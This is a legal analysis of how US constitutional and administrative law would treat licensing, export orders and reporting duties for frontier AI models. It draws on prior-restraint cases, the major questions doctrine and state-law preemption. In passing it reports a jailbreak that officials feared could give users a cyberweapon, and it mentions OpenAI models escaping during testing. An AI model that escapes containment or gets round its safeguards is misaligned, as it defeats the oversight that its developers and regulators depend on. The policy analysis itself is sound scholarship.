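### Prior restraint and the film censors

A *prior restraint* is a rule that forbids speech until the government permits it, and courts presume such rules are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Anthropic's draft sets a similar standard, so it would probably survive even if a court treated a model like a newspaper. If a court did not treat a model that way, the draft would make the government prove more than the Constitution requires.

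Licensing systems can be lawful with the right procedure. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
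- The court must decide promptly, and any restraint before then may only preserve the status quo.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

Maryland's board had no deadline, and in the one reported appeal, a film's exhibitor waited six months before winning. The Court did not say exactly how short the delay must be. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it gave customs officials 14 days to go to court over allegedly obscene imports and gave judges 60 days to decide the case.

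An AI law could follow the same pattern. The agency might have 30 days to test a model, since testing takes longer than reviewing photographs. The developer could then release the model unless the agency had sued, in which case the court would have 60 days to rule. Even these deadlines could delay a release by three months, a quarter of the useful life of a model that is obsolete within a year.

Congress might not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in parks, because officials did not judge what anyone would say there. Clear standards and effective court review were enough. A licence that depends on whether a model can break into computers resembles a park permit more than film censorship, but one that depends on what the model tells people about viruses is harder to classify.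 Congress would be wise to include the safeguards anyway, because they are a small burden compared with losing the whole law.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that approval rules would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint if the procedure were fair. They are less optimistic about classifying AI research as secret, because that would directly stop people from publishing ideas. Their caution about secrecy is more persuasive because they think both measures are sound policy.

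### Software that both speaks and acts

Courts have already considered whether people need permission to publish software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology and required a licence to export it. Posting it online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it.

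In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use *source code*, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. It found the licensing rules an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, allowed some applications to wait indefinitely and provided no meaningful court review. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not a precedent, though its reasoning is still useful to a challenger.

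In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, did not need a licence to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he needed one to post the same code online. The court said judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

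*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed how much that qualification could matter. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it told programmers.

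The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, has since gone further. New Jersey made it a crime to give people without a gun-making licence the digital files for printing a gun. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that upheld the dismissal of a challenge to this law. The panel held that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code if nobody uses it or intends to use it for expression, and that the challengers had not given enough facts to show such a use.

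In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (August 2026), Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. A court in Ohio considers a program's function when it decides whether a restriction is justified, while a court in New Jersey can reject a challenge because of the program's function before the government has to justify the restriction.

### TikTok and national security

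The government's most useful recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had prohibited American companies from distributing or hosting the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, many of them to express their opinions. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law.

The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data did not depend on what anyone said on the app. It gave substantial weight to the government's predictions and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. Such deference would help Congress regulate a model whose worst harms had not yet occurred. A state would probably receive less deference, since national security is mainly a federal responsibility.

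But *TikTok* was a narrow case. The Court stressed the app's scale and its vulnerability to a foreign adversary, and neither point applies directly to a new model from an American company. The law also did not require TikTok to submit its content or software to an official for approval. The decision therefore helps the government more on the level of scrutiny than on the procedure a licensing law must follow.

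### The export order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI which stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

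Officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards, which they believed could give users a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

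The order's legal basis was doubtful. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a customer who sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers never receives the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic has "released" the model to that customer. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights much better, but restricting access to them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.

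The order also resembled the licensing system in *Bernstein*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the order for lacking formal tests or agreed thresholds. The order also lacked the deadline that *Freedman* requires, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic could still have raised a constitutional claim, perhaps on behalf of its American users, who lost access although the order did not name them.

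No court decided these questions. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can lift an order before a judge rules on the merits and issue a similar one later, which weakens court review in practice.

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release it widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such cooperation is voluntary in name only. If the First Amendment protects the release of a model, a developer could cite *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. The developer would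 have to prove that officials threatened it rather than just made a request. The order against Anthropic would be good evidence of a threat, but few developers want to sue the officials who must approve their next model.

### Three versions of one licensing rule

Suppose Congress passed this rule:

> A frontier developer may not deploy a frontier model without approval. The agency may refuse approval only if tests show that the model can substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or can break into well-defended computers, and no available safeguard would adequately reduce the danger.

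The rule has the *Freedman* safeguards, including the deadlines above. Its chances depend on what "deploy" means.

In a licensing law, "deploy" could mean letting customers use a model on the developer's servers. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on users' right to receive a model's answers and on developers' editorial choices, as xAI does in Colorado. On that view, refusing a licence would block millions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones.

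The government could reduce this problem by approving only part of a service. If a model is dangerous only when it can run commands on other computers, the agency could approve it as a chatbot but not as an agent. A developer would still object that approval is unnecessary because a hosted model can be switched off within hours, as Anthropic showed in June. The government could answer that a few hours are enough for a serious cyberattack, and that a recipe for a pathogen cannot be taken back once someone has it.

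**Published weights.** Posting a model's parameters for anyone to download looks much more like what Bernstein wanted to do. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, whereas engineers write training code to be read. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes.

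That argument is good but incomplete. Researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, and share modified versions to demonstrate their findings. After the Third Circuit's ruling, a challenger should describe those uses in detail in its complaint. The developer would also have less room to compromise, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The agency would have to judge the model without those safeguards and might refuse approval more often.

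The government's best reason to require approval in advance applies to the release of model weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. That reason would disappear if people could already download an equally dangerous model from China. The rule should therefore exempt weights that add little to what is already available, and it should never apply to papers about a model.

**Internal use.** If the rule covered only use by the developer's own staff, it would not cut off any public audience. Staff could argue that they use the model to write and do research, but a rule about access to a dangerous tool differs from a rule about what researchers may publish. The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth would raise a similar question. They look more like limits on an industrial process than on speech, at least if they do not restrict the exchange of research ideas.

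Placing government evaluators inside a company raises a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for their guest records before being penalized for refusing. Congress could give developers the same opportunity, with an exception for emergencies.

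| What needs approval | Chance of surviving with the *Freedman* safeguards | Chance without them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 85% | 70% |
| Hosted service | 65% | 35% |
| Published weights | 50% | 20% |

These are rough estimates for a federal law with narrow grounds for refusal. Courts are most likely to strike down an approval rule for published weights, because it stops an act of publication, often by people who charge nothing, and because courts disagree about whether functional code is speech. If the Supreme Court adopted the Third Circuit's approach, that rule would be considerably more likely to survive.

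### Drugs and aircraft need approval too

Supporters of licensing often note that companies cannot sell a new drug or airliner in the United States without federal approval, and that courts do not treat this as censorship. Mark and Scher use both industries, along with nuclear power, as models for regulating AI. These examples show that requiring approval in advance is not unconstitutional in itself, even when the process takes years and is expensive.

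But pills don't communicate with patients, and when drug regulation does restrict communication, the First Amendment applies. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a law that exempted certain custom-made drugs from normal approval only if pharmacists did not advertise them. Congress could regulate the drugs, but it had not shown that doing so required suppressing truthful advertising.

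A court can compare a model to either the pill or the advertisement. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar choice in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people became seriously ill from eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. The court refused to treat the book's ideas as a defective product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, like a compass.

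An agent that controls a power station is more like the chart, and a chatbot that explains the history of nuclear weapons is more like the book. Frontier models can do both jobs, so the analogy with aircraft supports basing approval on what a model can do to the world, but not on whether officials like its answers. An agency that refuses approval should therefore record which of these concerns led it to do so.

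### Ordering a released model off the market

A shutdown order is easier to defend than a refusal to approve an untried model, because it can rest on what the model has already done. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookshop where prostitution had taken place, because the state was responding to illegal conduct unrelated to the books. A government that shut down an AI agent for breaking into hospital computer systems could make the same argument, even if customers also used the agent to write letters.

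The precedent would not support shutting down a chatbot because of its answers. It would also be weaker if officials used a minor security fault as a pretext to punish a developer they disliked. Anthropic could have alleged such a pretext in June, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another measure.

Developers also have a right to fair procedure before the government takes away their property. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. In a real emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as the Supreme Court accepted in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), when the city wanted to destroy apparently rotten poultry before anyone could eat it. Unlike destroyed poultry, a model can be switched back on, so an emergency order should expire within days unless a judge extends it.

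With these limits, an order against a model that had repeatedly carried out cyberattacks would have about an 85% chance of surviving in court. An order based on the escape of OpenAI's models during testing in July would be harder to defend, as it would be in the EU. An American court would probably not require the government to choose the mildest effective measure, but a federal agency would normally have to explain how withdrawing a model from sale would prevent another escape.

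## The 2023 compute-reporting order and the major questions doctrine

Congress has passed none of the bills on government approval, so a president who wants to regulate frontier developers has to rely on an older statute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no court ruled on it. The order is still a good test case for the major questions doctrine because it applied an old statute to a technology that Congress could not have had in mind.

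### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

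- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of *red-team tests*, which look for dangerous abilities such as helping novices make biological weapons, and any safety measures they had taken.

The order asked for test results but did not expressly require developers to run any tests.

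Commerce sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required developers to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, and Commerce would have kept the answers confidential. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Trump revoked the order before Commerce adopted the rule.

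### Whether the 1950 statute reached this far

Most of the DPA helps the government get supplies. Title I lets the president make companies put defence contracts first, and Title III lets him subsidise production. Biden relied on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president require reports and inspect records and property as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

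Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that this was not enough. Presidents have mostly used the DPA to deal with shortages of tangible goods, such as masks during the pandemic, and AI was not in short supply. In Mehra's view, section 705 covers only information that the government needs to carry out the rest of the Act, whereas Biden seemed to want information for future regulation. Mehra would require a clear "nexus" between the reports and national defence. This test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which an appeals court struck down President Clinton's order on government contractors. Its remarks about a nexus carry less weight as authority because it struck down the order for conflicting with labour law.

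Mehra also objects that the order rested on vague concerns about bias and transparency. The passages Mehra quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. The section that created the reporting duty was about keeping reliable AI available, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. In its more specific proposal, Commerce explained that makers of military aircraft and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know whether models were reliable and hard to sabotage.

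*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the legal think tank LawAI, calls the public objections to the order "legally dubious" but accepts that the reporting duty was unusual. Commerce's earlier surveys covered an industry at one point in time, and it had last surveyed AI in 1994. The order's real weakness was that developers would have had to keep reporting indefinitely, in peacetime.

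### From power plants to tariffs

The Supreme Court first used the phrase "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity production from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court was suspicious because the agency claimed a new power to reshape an industry and Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme. It held that the agency needed clear authorisation from Congress for such a power.

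| Case | What the government wanted to do | Vote | Justices relying on the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Shift electricity production away from coal | 6–3 against | 6 |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Cancel about $430 billion in student debt | 6–3 against | 6 |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Impose tariffs under an emergency law | 6–3 against | 3 |

In *Learning Resources*, the Court held that a 1977 law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him tax them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026), but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion on major questions (Venable, 2026). Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

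The doctrine has more support than that vote suggests. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh had all relied on it in 2022 and 2023, and they dissented in the tariff case because they thought the president had the power to impose the tariffs. Four opinions in the case embrace the doctrine, each in its own way, according to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Gorsuch treats it as a constitutional safeguard against presidents taking power from Congress. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute sensibly in context, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

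For a defence statute like the DPA, the justices' disagreement about national security could decide the case. Roberts refused to make an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergencies or foreign affairs, but that part of his opinion is not binding because only three justices supported it. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the doctrine does not apply to national security or foreign policy. If he holds to that view and the three liberal justices still reject the doctrine, a developer would need all five other justices to apply it, including two who voted to uphold the tariffs.

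Two other decisions affect how a court would read the DPA or a new AI law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended its 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, so Commerce's view of what "national defence" covers would carry much less weight. But the Court added that Congress can give an agency discretion, for instance by using the word "appropriate", which appears in Section 705.

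*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much power Congress may give an agency, even when it does so clearly. The Court upheld, 6–3, a fund through which phone companies subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, set the amount. The Court found this lawful because the statute gave the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some limits. The test is lenient, and a frontier AI law with a stated aim and a few limits should pass it. EU law is stricter because the legislature must settle the essential elements itself.

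### How a court would probably have ruled

A court would first have asked whether the reporting duty was a major question. Developers could have argued that AI was already a large industry and a prominent political issue. Mehra notes that legislators introduced 694 AI bills across 45 states in 2024, and that compliance might delay products. But a court has to consider the power the agency claims as well as the importance of the industry. The duty did not stop anyone from training or selling a model. At $200 an hour, 5,000 hours of paperwork a year would cost the whole industry $1 million, compared with the $430 billion in student debt at issue in Biden v. Nebraska. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, reports that for most justices significance alone does not trigger the doctrine.

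If a court had applied the doctrine, Commerce could have relied on section 705, which expressly authorises the president to require reports. The EPA and the tariff lawyers had to find a large power in general words, whereas Commerce needed only the power that the section describes. The dispute would then have been about whether Commerce's questions were linked to national defence, and it had a reasonable explanation for most of them. A judge might have struck down the open-ended power to ask about anything that raised national security concerns, or objected to indefinite reporting, while leaving the basic reporting duty in place.

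The government's chances would have been much worse if it had used the DPA to impose a stronger duty. These estimates are rough.

| Duty under the DPA | Best authority | Main weakness | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs and existing test results | Section 705's power to require reports | Reporting never ends | 75% |
| Run new safety tests | Section 705's powers to require reports and inspect property | The developer must create information, not just hand it over | 35% |
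| Stop training or releasing a model | Title I's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" | A law for increasing supply would restrict it | 5% |

The government could defend a testing requirement by arguing that it cannot know whether a model is safe for military use until somebody tests it. That argument works best for a narrow duty. Even Mehra would let the president make developers evaluate whether their models can counter cyberattacks on defence networks. A general duty to test every frontier model before release is harder to justify under the DPA. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that Title VII mainly helps officials administer the DPA and gives no clear basis for compulsory vetting. The military could avoid much of this dispute by requiring tests in its contracts, though that would cover only the models it buys.

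A ban would almost certainly fail. LawAI describes how the government might attempt one, by allocating scarce chips only to developers with a licence or by ordering other developers to work on something else. It calls this "unprecedentedly aggressive", and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The justices who reject the major questions doctrine might well vote against a ban too, as they did against the tariffs. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War, even though he said the army needed the steel.

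### Using old statutes to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A leaked draft had also attacked California's SB 53, but the final version did not mention it.

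A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that the order only gave instructions to federal officials. The order directed the Justice Department to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. It also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI models' outputs.

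The FCC has the weakest case. According to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), its statute covers telecommunications and, to a lesser extent, "information services", and existing precedents put AI systems in neither category. The FCC also has nothing like section 705 of the DPA. If it tried to override several states' laws by claiming power over an industry it had never regulated, the major questions doctrine would favour the states. An FCC standard that displaced SB 53 would have perhaps a 5% chance of surviving.

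The FTC enforces a broader statute, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that users expect a model to pursue their objectives, so a developer that secretly steers answers towards another goal deceives them. Under this theory, federal law would override a state law that forces developers to do this. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law, even as revised, because developers might distort answers to avoid liability when their customers discriminate.

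This theory might defeat a state law that required secret distortion. It has little to do with SB 53, which makes developers publish information and forbids them to mislead the public, so a developer can obey both SB 53 and the FTC. Even in Colorado, a developer that openly explains its adjustments would not be deceiving anyone. The FTC could reply that such adjustments are hard to explain fully, but a risk of deception is a weaker argument than a real conflict between two laws.

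A policy statement also cannot override state law by itself. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) points out that the FTC's AI cases appear to have produced no decisions on the merits for the agency to summarise, so the statement would only give the agency's own interpretation. After *Loper Bright*, a judge need not defer to that interpretation. The First Amendment may also limit the FTC. If training choices are expressive, as xAI argued in Colorado with the Justice Department's support, the federal government would have trouble punishing a developer for "ideological" training. The FTC's theory probably has less than a 10% chance of overriding SB 53.

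The Justice Department could also argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed after *National Pork Producers*, since the main laws do not favour local companies.

Threatening to withhold grants may be more effective, at least in poorer states, though the legal basis for doing so is doubtful. States had planned to spend more than $21 billion of federal broadband money on things other than building networks, and the order put that money at risk. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for attaching immigration conditions to its grants, partly because Congress had not authorised the conditions. California and New York can afford to lose the money while they sue, but a small rural state might prefer to drop its AI bill.

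### What the administration has done since

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. In February, two members of Congress asked Commerce to put New York's RAISE Act on its list of onerous laws, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The list was due by 11 March, but Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that Commerce had not published it. The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado relied on equal protection, so it did not test the theories about old statutes.

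The public had until 31 July to comment on the FTC's proposal. Stateline asked the agency which state or city laws currently violated federal law and got no answer. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House had also sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law in March. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covered a panel where lawmakers and lobbyists were still arguing over whether federal law should override the states.

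For frontier models, the administration mostly avoided the problem by asking developers to cooperate. A voluntary scheme needs no clear authorisation from Congress, because a developer can refuse. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline set the period at 90 days. Officials will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify.

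Commerce's export order against Anthropic ten days later was compulsory, and the tariff ruling would have made its doubtful legal basis harder to defend. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably still have required clear authorisation, even though the order concerned foreigners.

### Wording that would remove the problem

A president could try to repair the 2023 order by tying every question to a specific defence need, as Mehra recommends. That would help with reports but would not create a power to ban models. The DPA is also a temporary law that Congress has to keep renewing; the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025. A new statute would be much safer. It could read:

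> (a) The Secretary of Commerce shall require any developer that trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations to report the training run, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. (b) The Secretary may require the developer to test whether the model can help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out major cyberattacks or evade human control. (c) The Secretary may prohibit release of the model if those tests show a substantial risk of mass casualties that no available safeguard would adequately reduce. (d) The Secretary may change the threshold by rule, so that it continues to cover the most capable models. (e) This Act overrides state laws that require the same reports to a state authority. It does not affect other state laws.

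Clauses (a) to (c) largely remove the major questions problem because they name the technology and grant each power separately, so no court would have to infer a power to ban from a power to collect reports. Clause (d) gives Commerce the kind of express discretion that *Loper Bright* allows, and the aim of covering "the most capable models" supplies the principle that *Consumers' Research* requires. Clause (e) lets Congress settle the argument about state law either way.

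The First Amendment would still apply, so clause (c) would need deadlines and prompt court review. Most of the 2026 bills already name a regulator and its powers, which should protect them from the major questions doctrine. But if Congress passed a vaguer statute that told Commerce only to "promote safe AI", a future administration might read it as a power to license every frontier model, and developers would have a good chance of using the doctrine to defeat that reading in court.
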